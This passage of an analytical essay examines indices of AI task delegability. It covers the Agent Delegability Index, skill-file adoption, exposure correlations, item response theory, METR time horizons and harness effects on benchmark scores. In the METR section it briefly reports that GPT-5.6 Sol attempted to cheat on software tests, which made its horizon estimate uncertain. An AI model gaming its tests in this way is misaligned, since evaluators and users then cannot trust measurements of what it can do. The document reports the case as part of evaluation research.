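where *m* is the number of minutes a person needs. The curve rises and then falls, with its top where ln *m* = 0.87 / (2 × 0.18), or at roughly 11 minutes. The researchers report 11.8 minutes, presumably from unrounded coefficients. They suggest that very short tasks are often moments within physical or personal work, while long ones usually contain a step that needs a human. A single such step keeps the whole task at L2, so splitting a long task could produce several L3 tasks without any improvement in the agent. Nobody timed the work, either. The rating models estimated the minutes in the same response as the level, so the curve describes what the models believe about task length.

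Average ADI is 48.7 per cent in high-income countries and 22.5 per cent in low-income ones. Each occupation has the same score everywhere, so the gap arises because poorer countries have more farm and manual workers and fewer office workers. The index would miss any effect of working with poor internet connections or paper records on how well agents do the same job in a poorer country. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, found a similar gap in exposure across 141 countries, using scores based on the judgements of 1,640 workers and a panel of experts. The share of white-collar jobs alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation between countries. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to Anthropic's models, and it mostly reflects which jobs people have.

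### Two raters and one imagined agent

The world figure depends heavily on which model rates the tasks, at 35.3 per cent with Sonnet alone and 51.4 per cent with Haiku alone. The published figure of 35.2 per cent counts a task only if both models place it at L2 or above. Requiring Haiku's agreement lowered Sonnet's figure by only 0.1 percentage points, so the published figure effectively reflects Sonnet's ratings. If the researchers had used the higher level whenever the models disagreed, the figure would have been about 51.5 per cent.

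Little of the gap between the two models' ratings is due to chance; Haiku tends to rate tasks as more delegable than Sonnet does. When each model rated 100 tasks a second time, Sonnet gave the same level as before on 95 of them and Haiku on 87.

The 16-point gap between Sonnet and Haiku is a measure of uncertainty about D, not evidence that delegability depends on the system. Both models were judging the same imagined agent. In the relation D(*t*, *s*, *c*), the index fixes *s* as an agent of October 2026 and *c* as work with a clear goal and access, so only the task varies.

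Changing the instructions raised Sonnet's ratings much more than Haiku's. The main ratings used a one-line instruction that introduced the model as an expert rater of occupational tasks. A test on a sample of 1,500 tasks replaced this line with the default instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which tell the model that it is an agent with tools. Sonnet's mean level rose from 1.04 to 1.53, and the share of tasks it placed at L2 or above rose from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent. Haiku's mean level rose only from 1.36 to 1.40.

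Changing the instructions did not make any agent more capable. Telling Sonnet that it was an agent may have led it to rate a better agent than the one in the prompt, in which case the instructions changed the system being rated. Even so, the result concerns how a model arrives at its ratings. Estimating the effect of the system would require keeping the rater and its instructions the same and changing only the description of the agent, say from an agent with tools to a chatbot without them. That comparison would show how the model's ratings depend on the system described, though not what either system can do.

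Exposure ratings also vary with the rater and the information the rater is given. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a test by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied the same exposure rubric to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels, and their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), seven models rated all the O\*NET tasks twice, once with little more than the task and the rubric, and once with news and research about AI, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to find the step that takes up most of the time. The added material lowered the average score from 0.465 to 0.311.

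Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used models from three developers to rate how readily a model could learn each task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The resulting occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 across the developers' models. The order of occupations seems more reliable than their absolute scores, so an index of this kind is probably more useful for comparing occupations than for estimating what percentage of work can be delegated.

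Fixing the reference technology by date at least makes clear which systems the ratings describe. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of the older indices, points out that the best-known exposure scores describe a language model of early 2023, and economists still use them. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño plan to re-rate the tasks as agents improve, and they warn that the editions will not be interchangeable. If newer models also replace Sonnet and Haiku as raters, a rise in the world figure could come from better agents or from raters that give higher scores to the same agents. The researchers could separate the two effects by having the old raters score the new agents as well.

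### What the human raters disagreed about

People rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' ratings. Their ratings agreed closely with the models' consensus (weighted kappa 0.85), and they chose the same level for 71 per cent of tasks. They gave higher ratings overall, placing 45.7 per cent of the tasks at L2 or above, compared with 36.7 per cent for the consensus.

The largest practical difference was over full delegation. The human raters put 50 of the 300 tasks, about 17 per cent, at L3, and the consensus put 42 of those 50 at L2. These 42 make up nearly half of the 87 disagreements (agreement was 71 per cent), and others must have concerned whether a task reached L2 at all. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño therefore go a little too far in concluding that the disagreement is almost entirely about whether finished work still needs a human check. The sample does not represent the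 world's work, so the 17 per cent can't be compared directly with the headline figure of 2.5 per cent, but it does suggest that a different view of checking could multiply the headline figure several times over.

Whether finished work needs a check depends on the task, on how often the agent gets it right, and on how much an undetected mistake would harm the delegator. A rater who sees only a task statement from O\*NET has to guess the last two. For instance, a firm might accept an agent's sorted mailing list unchecked for a newsletter but check every line for medical results, even though the task statement could be the same.

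The human check is also weaker than the one planned. Before the main ratings began, the researchers registered a design in which three people would each rate 1,500 tasks. To save time and money, they replaced it with the 300 tasks, which a group led by co-author Jiménez Londoño rated with help from students. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so we can't tell how much the raters disagreed. A third Claude model, which could search the web, also agreed closely with the consensus (kappa 0.87), but all three models come from Anthropic and may make the same errors. Repeating the ratings with models from other developers and independent people would be an obvious next step. The index is a preprint from October 2026, and the researchers say they will add the three human raters in a second version.

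### Agents that people have published

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) instead looks at what people have already set agents up to do. Its Agentic Adoption Index uses skill files, short documents that tell an agent when and how to do a particular job, which many people publish on GitHub. Lee and colleagues argue that a skill file is better evidence of delegation than a chat because someone took the trouble to specify the work in advance.

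They started with about 3.8 million files collected in July 2026. After they removed files that were unreadable, very short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicated, 887,568 remained. A language model then turned the description in each file, and each of 17,951 O\*NET task statements, into a list of 384 numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. The score for an occupation is

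AAI = Σ *w* · (1/*N*) Σ sim(*t*, *f*),

where *w* is the importance of task *t* within the occupation, *f* is a skill file and *N* is the number of files. The inner sum runs over all the files and the outer one over the occupation's tasks.

Computer programmers scored highest of the 748 occupations, at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another and are not percentages. The score rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid experts may not be able to spell out their work in advance, or may not want to.

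Because all the vectors have the same length, a task's average similarity to the files equals its similarity to the average file. Suppose 5,000 bookkeepers publish excellent files for reconciling accounts. Those files would make up about 0.6 per cent of the collection and barely change the score for reconciliation, even though thousands of people had delegated it. A task scores well if its description resembles the typical file on GitHub, which probably favours descriptions that use the language of software and analysis. This may be why industrial production managers score slightly higher than web developers.

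The sample is also unusual because people who write and publish skill files tend to be technically skilled early adopters, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the analysis with about 53,000 files from the Manus Skills Marketplace and got similar results, but the contributors there are probably early adopters as well. The index is evidence only of attempts to delegate, because publishing a file doesn't show that the agent did the job well or that anybody accepted its work.

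Across occupations, the Agentic Adoption Index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's learnability ratings, 0.47 with a measure of exposure and 0.26 with a measure of Claude use. Lee and colleagues infer that people build agents where the technology can dependably do the work, while casual chat spreads more widely. That is plausible, but the usage measure is a poor test of it because at least half of the occupations score at or near zero, which leaves little variation to rank. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, Anthropic's usage measure also sets a task's use to zero if an earlier exposure index rated the task as unexposed, even if people do use Claude for it.

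### Delegability compared with exposure

The exposure index behind that filter comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Its rubric puts a task in class E1 if a language model alone would at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, in E2 if this would require additional software, and in E0 if neither would be enough. In the most common version of the score, E1 counts as 1, E2 as 0.5 and E0 as 0. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

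Other exposure indices start from human abilities or patents rather than time saved. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) asked 2,000 people whether ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, could be used for each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET. An occupation's score depends on the abilities it needs. Webb (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of tasks and built separate measures for AI, software and robots.

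Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño report how closely ADI follows each of these across occupations.

| Measure | Correlation with ADI |
|---|---|
| Exposure (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.93 |
| Exposure (Felten and colleagues) | 0.89 |
| Observed use of Claude | 0.69 |
| AI patents (Webb) | 0.11 |
| Software patents (Webb) | −0.26 |
| Robot patents (Webb) | −0.74 |

The two researchers had registered in advance that a correlation above 0.80 with exposure would mean their index added little. They accept this result for the ranking of occupations, but argue that the index is still valuable for its levels, barriers and country coverage. That seems fair. The 2023 exposure scores give nearly the same ranking of which occupations agents can affect most.

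The high correlations don't show that exposure and delegability are the same for a single task. An occupation's score averages many tasks, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. The correlations also don't support the 35.2 per cent figure, because halving every occupation's score would leave them unchanged.

Manual work may also explain much of these high correlations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's learnability index correlated with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores at 0.91 across all occupations. When they left out physical tasks, about 44 per cent of the total, the correlation fell to 0.38. Almost any index of what software can do will rate stonemasons low and accountants high. We can't tell from the 0.93 correlation whether delegability and exposure scores still agree when the comparison is between accountants and editors.

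Even so, the high correlations give some support to the view that delegability depends on the task. Eloundou and colleagues rated a language model from early 2023, while Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño rated agents that can work alone for hours. If changing the system changed which tasks were most delegable, the order of occupations should have changed more than it did. Better systems of this kind seem to do more of the same sort of work, as in the simple additive model of ability and difficulty. A shared bias among language models can't fully explain the agreement, because the scores of Felten and colleagues came from people and correlate at 0.89.

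The correlation with robot patents, −0.74, suggests the opposite. The occupations that software agents could affect most tend to be those robots could affect least, and no single scale of difficulty can produce such a reversal. The order of tasks may be fairly stable among systems built on language models, but it depends on the kind of machine. However, these comparisons are between predictions, and a stable order of occupations could hide many reversals among individual tasks.

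The conditions a rating assumes also matter more than the correlations suggest. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated exposure with different amounts of credit for E2 tasks and the small group of tasks that need image or video understanding. In Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, 5.5 million American workers are in highly exposed occupations if these tasks get no credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. The tasks and ratings are the same in both cases, and the totals differ mostly because full credit assumes that somebody has built the necessary software and connections. The Agent Delegability Index similarly assumes that agents have the access they need, although its raters saw access as a barrier for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of office work. It would be useful to know how far the 35.2 per cent falls if agents have only the access that firms give them today.

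### Delegability compared with use

ADI has a correlation of 0.69 with Claude use, so the two share a little under half of their variation across occupations. People tend to use Claude more in jobs that the raters consider delegable, but there are many exceptions. The correlation doesn't show that these people are delegating, because someone who asks Claude for advice on a spreadsheet and someone who hands over the whole spreadsheet both count as users.

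Usage logs are also an uncertain guide to what people in a given occupation do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their own national survey of American workers with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4 across tasks. One reason is that a chat seldom reveals the user's job, so a lawyer editing a contract and a nurse editing a letter may both look like editors. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task.

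Bick and colleagues surveyed workers about their own tasks and found that exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score, and between 7 and 44 per cent across tasks. Use also varies widely among people who do the same task, which a score for the task can't explain. Even for the most common use, reading documents for technical information, only 61.3 per cent of the workers who do the task use generative AI for it.

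Receptionists are among the occupations with the largest share of fully delegable work in the Agent Delegability Index, yet in Bick and colleagues' survey only 7.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI at work, a smaller share than among janitors. Receptionists may lack access or permission, their employers may not have considered using AI, or the models' ratings may not account for how much of the job consists of dealing with visitors. To find out which, someone would have to give an agent the work and measure how much of it the agent gets right.

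## Separating the difficulty of a task from the ability of a system

If an agent gets half of a receptionist's bookings wrong, the result alone doesn't show whether the bookings are hard or the agent is weak. Exam marks present the same problem. Psychologists deal with it by giving many people the same questions and estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Researchers now use versions of this method, called *item response theory*, on AI systems.

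### Success as ability minus difficulty

In the simplest version, the chance that system *s* succeeds at task *t* is

*P*(*s*, *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*(*s*) − *d*(*t*))),

where *a* is the ability of the system and *d* the difficulty of the task. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Here are the chances for two systems, with abilities 1 and 3, on two tasks, with difficulties 0 and 2.

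| | Easier task (*d* = 0) | Harder task (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker system (*a* = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Stronger system (*a* = 3) | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The weaker system is as likely to succeed at the easier task as the stronger system is at the harder one, because the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. A delegator who accepts a success rate of 0.7 could give the weaker system only the easier task but could give the stronger system both tasks.

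The model makes the strong assumption that moving from an easier task to a harder one divides every system's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. The weaker system's odds are about 2.7 on the easier task and 0.37 on the harder one, and the stronger system's are about 20 and 2.7. In both cases, the harder task divides the odds by 7.4. If real systems behaved like this, the difference in difficulty between two tasks would be a property of the tasks and would not depend on which system was used to measure it.

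The difficulty values are less independent of the systems tested. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the gap between any ability and any difficulty, so the predictions stay the same. A difficulty of 2 therefore means nothing until researchers choose a zero point. Test results can show only how difficult a task is relative to other tasks and to the abilities of the systems that attempted them. To give a task a difficulty that makes sense on its own, researchers have to tie the scale to something other than the systems' results.

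### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software and research. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four files, takes three seconds. Working out the rules for converting some data to another format and writing a program to do it takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. Professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the length themselves.

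Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

*P* = σ(*β* · (ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where σ is the logistic function, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, *h*, is the agent's *50 per cent time horizon*. A task of length *h* makes the bracket zero, so the agent has an even chance of completing it.

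If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the formula simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*). The agent has a 60/75, or 80 per cent, chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 60/300, or 20 per cent, chance of completing a four-hour task.

The times humans take to complete the tasks fix the difficulties in advance, so nobody can add a constant to them. Each agent's horizon can also be calculated without other agents' results. In ordinary item response theory, as Kwa and colleagues point out, one agent's score can depend on how others performed, because the difficulties are estimated from all the agents' results.

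A one-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds at about half the tasks that would take a person an hour. The agent itself may take much more or much less time. The horizon therefore does not measure how long somebody can leave an agent alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of its latest estimates, also gives a horizon at 80 per cent success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

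The horizons have grown very quickly. The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues with later METR estimates reported by the journalist Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* and by The Decoder in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR has revised its tasks over time, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Reported by |
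|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | The Decoder |

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Progress since 2024 looks faster. METR's January 2026 revision put the recent doubling time at 89 days, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

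The latest estimates are also the least certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If an agent completed every task, the formula would fit better as *h* increased, so there would be no upper limit on the estimate. By mid-2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours because it depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026).

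Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also say in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The time a human takes to complete a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, because it depends on the human. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a handful of real problems from one of METR's own software projects, comparing the project's maintainers with skilled contractors who had never seen it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

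METR's horizons are therefore best read as the time a skilled outsider would need for a task. A manager who hears of a 12-hour horizon will probably think of work that takes her own staff 12 hours. An outsider might need weeks for that work, and the agent would probably fail at it.

### Difficulty estimated from benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does without human times. It uses scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Its formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

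σ(*k*(*b*) · (*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*))),

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark, and *k* how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The index uses the values that best reproduce all the scores at once.

Few models have results on every benchmark, but the results overlap. If an old model and an intermediate one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the intermediate one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the intermediate model links the other two. The index can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common.

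The benchmark scores don't determine the zero point of this scale or the size of its units, so Epoch sets both by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model that scores 150 is about as capable as GPT-5 across these benchmarks. The score can't be converted into hours of work or an error rate. Because the index assigns one difficulty to a whole benchmark, it also doesn't help a delegator choose between the tasks inside it.

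The extra factor *k* also matters for delegability, because it can make one task easier for a weak system and another easier for a strong one, even if the only difference between the systems is a single ability score. Suppose that one task has difficulty 0 and *k* = 0.5, perhaps because luck or lenient marking blurs the results, and another has difficulty 1 and *k* = 2. A system of ability 0 succeeds at them with chances of 0.50 and 0.12, while a system of ability 3 has chances of 0.82 and 0.98. The weaker system does better on the first task and the stronger one does better on the second.

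### The ranking test

People can speak of a task's own delegability to the extent that tasks have the same order of difficulty for different systems. If filing were easier than bookkeeping, and bookkeeping easier than auditing, for every system, the order would depend on the tasks alone, and a better system would only move the line between what AI can and can't do.

Economists often model the difficulty of a task separately from the ability of the system performing it. In the task models of Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), tasks lie along a line, machines can perform those up to a certain point, and automation moves that point. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) applies a similar idea to knowledge work. People in the model face problems of varying difficulty and solve the ones they know enough to handle. Less knowledgeable people try the problems first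 and pass the ones they can't solve to experts. AI agents enter this economy with one fixed level of knowledge, equal to that of either routine workers or experts.

Even in this model, knowledge alone doesn't determine what firms delegate. Ide and Talamàs compare AI that can do the work itself with AI that can only advise, for technical or regulatory reasons. Firms can't delegate a problem to the second kind, however much it knows. People in the model also seek help with problems they can't solve, so the model leaves out the shop owner's difficulty, an agent that returns a wrong answer as if it were right.

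A threshold model breaks down when the rankings cross. Suppose that two agents have these success rates.

| | Reconciliation | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Agent A's results fit the simple model only if reconciliation is the easier task, and agent B's fit only if payroll is easier, so no choice of abilities and difficulties fits both. The model's best fit treats the agents as equally able and the tasks as equally difficult, and predicts a success rate of 0.75 in all four cells. A firm that wants a success rate of at least 0.85 should give reconciliation to A and payroll to B, because which task is more delegable depends on the agent.

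Statisticians would divide this table's variation in success into what comes from the tasks, what comes from the systems, and what comes from their *interaction*, which is the variation that the task and system averages don't predict. Both tasks average 0.75 and so do both systems, so all of the variation here is interaction. The first table in this section has no interaction if success is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds.

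Task and system can interact without changing which tasks are harder. On the 97 varied software tasks in Kwa and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 58 per cent and o4-mini 61 per cent. On seven research tasks of eight hours each, the rates were 4 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27 per cent for o4-mini. A single level of ability for each model can't explain this, since o4-mini is barely ahead on one set and far ahead on the other. But both models did worse on the research tasks, so the order of difficulty is the same for both.

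METR's curve can't be used for the ranking test because its formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent whose success falls with task length. For any such agent, the formula gives a higher success rate on every shorter task than on every longer one. Evidence for or against a common order has to come from results on individual tasks.

### How steeply success falls with length

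If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, only a narrow range of lengths separates the tasks a system almost always completes from those it almost always fails, so length is a good guide to what it can be given. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls progress on such a curve a crashing wave, because each better model suddenly makes a range of longer tasks feasible. Progress on a flatter curve is a rising tide, in which successive models improve gradually at short and long tasks alike.

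Mertens and colleagues tested which description fits ordinary work. They started from the tasks in O\*NET and kept those where GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 per cent. Another model wrote short, realistic examples of each task, including all the information needed to do it. Five language models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

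That standard is close to full delegation, which makes the study unusually relevant. It covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings. The models reached a rating of 7 in 60 per cent of cases and matched or beat an average worker in 49.7 per cent. Raters judged 27 per cent of the answers better than an average worker's.

Success fell only slightly with task length. Tasks that take a person ten times as long had log-odds of acceptance 0.27 lower, a drop of 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60 per cent. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found a drop of 1.08 in log-odds, which would be about 26 points starting from 60 per cent.

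Acceptance depended more on the kind of work than on its length. It ranged from 49.8 per cent for legal tasks to 69 per cent for written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, a gap about three times the effect of a tenfold increase in length. In about half of the 22 occupational groups, the effect of length was not distinguishable from zero. A delegator who sorted office tasks by how long they take would learn little about which ones to hand over to these models.

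Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their results differ from METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks lowered its slope only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in people's estimates of how long tasks take would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the difference. The researchers think it more likely that the tasks differ, since METR's have more definite solutions.

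The method of judging success may also matter. METR's tasks run on a computer, where a program tests the result. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, a week-long job becomes a written exercise with an answer of at most 700 words, and nobody tries the answer out. Raters may accept a plausible plan for a long project too readily, which would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out work that involves files, software or several exchanges with other people. Their flat curve is good evidence about self-contained written work, but it would be risky to apply it to an agent working for days in a firm's accounts.

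In the same study, newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, with slopes of −0.28 and −0.27. The simple model predicts this if progress only raises ability. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, but mostly on short tasks, with slopes of −0.32 and −0.23. So the benefit of a better system can depend on the task and on what makes the system better. Shorter tasks were still easier on average for both larger and smaller models, so on the ranking test the order by length did not reverse.

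A flat curve also makes progress look faster when it is measured by task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 to just over 70 per cent. Over the same period, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Both figures describe the same improvement. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.08, so a gain of about two percentage points is enough to double the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate.

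The success rate is the more useful of the two measures for deciding what to delegate, and Mertens and colleagues prefer it too. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. During the period, the best models never achieved an 80 per cent success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes. If the trend continues, the success rate would reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, though the researchers regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

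### Do systems find the same tasks hard?

Kwa and colleagues gave many models the same tasks, and the models' success rates had an average correlation of 0.73 with one another. This is evidence that tasks have a common order of difficulty across models, but the tasks range from a second to 30 hours, and agreement at the extremes raises the correlation. Nearly every model can recognise a shell script, and few of those tested could finish an eight-hour research project. Luck lowers the correlation, because each model had only about eight attempts at each task. The order of difficulty could still vary considerably between models for tasks of similar length, and a delegator is likely to be choosing between such tasks.

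The errors in the estimates are better evidence that models share an order of difficulty. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, and Kwa and colleagues found that a sample with more of the easy ones raises the estimated horizon of all the models together. Some tasks are therefore easier for all the models than the time people take would suggest.

Part of that order seems to reflect what the researchers call messiness. They scored tasks of a minute or more for 16 features, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Each additional feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. As models improved between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 points in both the messier and the tidier half, but the messier tasks remained harder. However, the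 researchers chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them. No task had more than 8 of the 16, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

The small test on METR's own software contains a case of crossing. Two of the problems each took a maintainer five minutes. Maintainers also scored the models' fixes from 0 (useless) to 1 (usable without changes).

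| | Program crashes when saving a plot | Second five-minute problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o did better on the crash, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the second problem. Each score is an average of only five attempts, so the pattern for GPT-4o could be luck, but Claude repaired the second problem perfectly every time. A third problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes, but none of the models completed it in about 30 attempts. Measured by human time, all three problems would be equally difficult.

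Models also fail for different reasons, which is one way the order of difficulty among tasks can change from one model to another. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only 2. GPT-4 gave up too early in 8 of its failures, and o1 in 16. Tasks that depend on recovering from a mistake probably became easier relative to tasks that depend on persistence. The comparison is imperfect, because o1 solved many of the tasks that defeated GPT-4, so its failures came from harder ones.

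If systems have different strengths, it makes sense to measure several abilities for each system and several demands for each task. Zhou and colleagues (2025) do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a question can make, including kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and had a language model rate test questions on each. They then built an ability profile for each of 15 language models from how its success changed as the demands increased. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that used only the question's text, particularly on questions unlike those used to build the predictor.

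This approach explains how two agents can each do a task that the other can't. Suppose that reconciliation needs level 4 in matching records and level 2 in applying rules, while payroll needs the reverse. An agent with level 4 in matching records and level 2 in applying rules can do only reconciliation, and an agent with the reverse levels can do only payroll. The demands still belong to the tasks, since somebody can rate them without looking at any agent's results, so the approach preserves a good part of the task view. But whether those demands make a task easy or hard depends on the system's abilities.

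Differences between kinds of work are easy to mistake for crossing. Kwa and colleagues found evidence that an agent's time horizon can differ by a large factor between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as driving and desktop computer use, although the data for many of them were less robust. In the November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America, models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

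These results show that the order of tasks by difficulty is different for AI than for people. If every language model is good at coding and poor at judgement, the models still share an order, and a threshold model may describe them well. The order would reverse only for a system that was better at judgement than at coding. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so models trained in similar ways will tend to have similar strengths, but a system trained differently might not share their order.

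The same distinction applies to the best-known experiment on uneven ability. In 2023, researchers from Harvard, MIT and other institutions gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. They called the boundary of what the model did well a *jagged frontier*, because it doesn't match what people find difficult. Banks (2026) summarises the results in a newsletter article, *The art of delegation in the age of AI*. Inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of more than 40 per cent higher quality. Outside it, consultants with GPT-4 were less likely than those without it to reach the right answer, by 19 per cent according to Banks.

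The experiment tested only GPT-4, now several generations old, and one model can't show whether different systems have different frontiers. But the experiment does show why a person's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to delegation. If the consultants had known which tasks were outside the frontier, they could have ignored GPT-4 on those tasks and done no worse than their colleagues without it.

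A 2026 follow-up by the same team examined 4,975 exchanges between AI and 244 of the firm's consultants. Banks reports that 60 per cent of the consultants worked with the AI throughout the problem, while 14 per cent did the analysis themselves and used the AI for particular steps. The remaining 26 per cent gave the AI the whole problem in a single prompt, and almost half of them accepted its answer unchanged.

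## The same model under different working conditions

Two consultants may get different results from the same AI model if one discusses a problem with it throughout and the other submits the problem in a single prompt. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. The cleanest comparisons change the harness, which is part of the system. Others change the conditions, such as the feedback people give or the standard the work must meet.

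### Two harnesses for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score compares the player's efficiency with people's, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that a model solved 60 per cent of the games.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both figures on the same day.

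With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models, whereas the Standard harness works the same way for every company's models.

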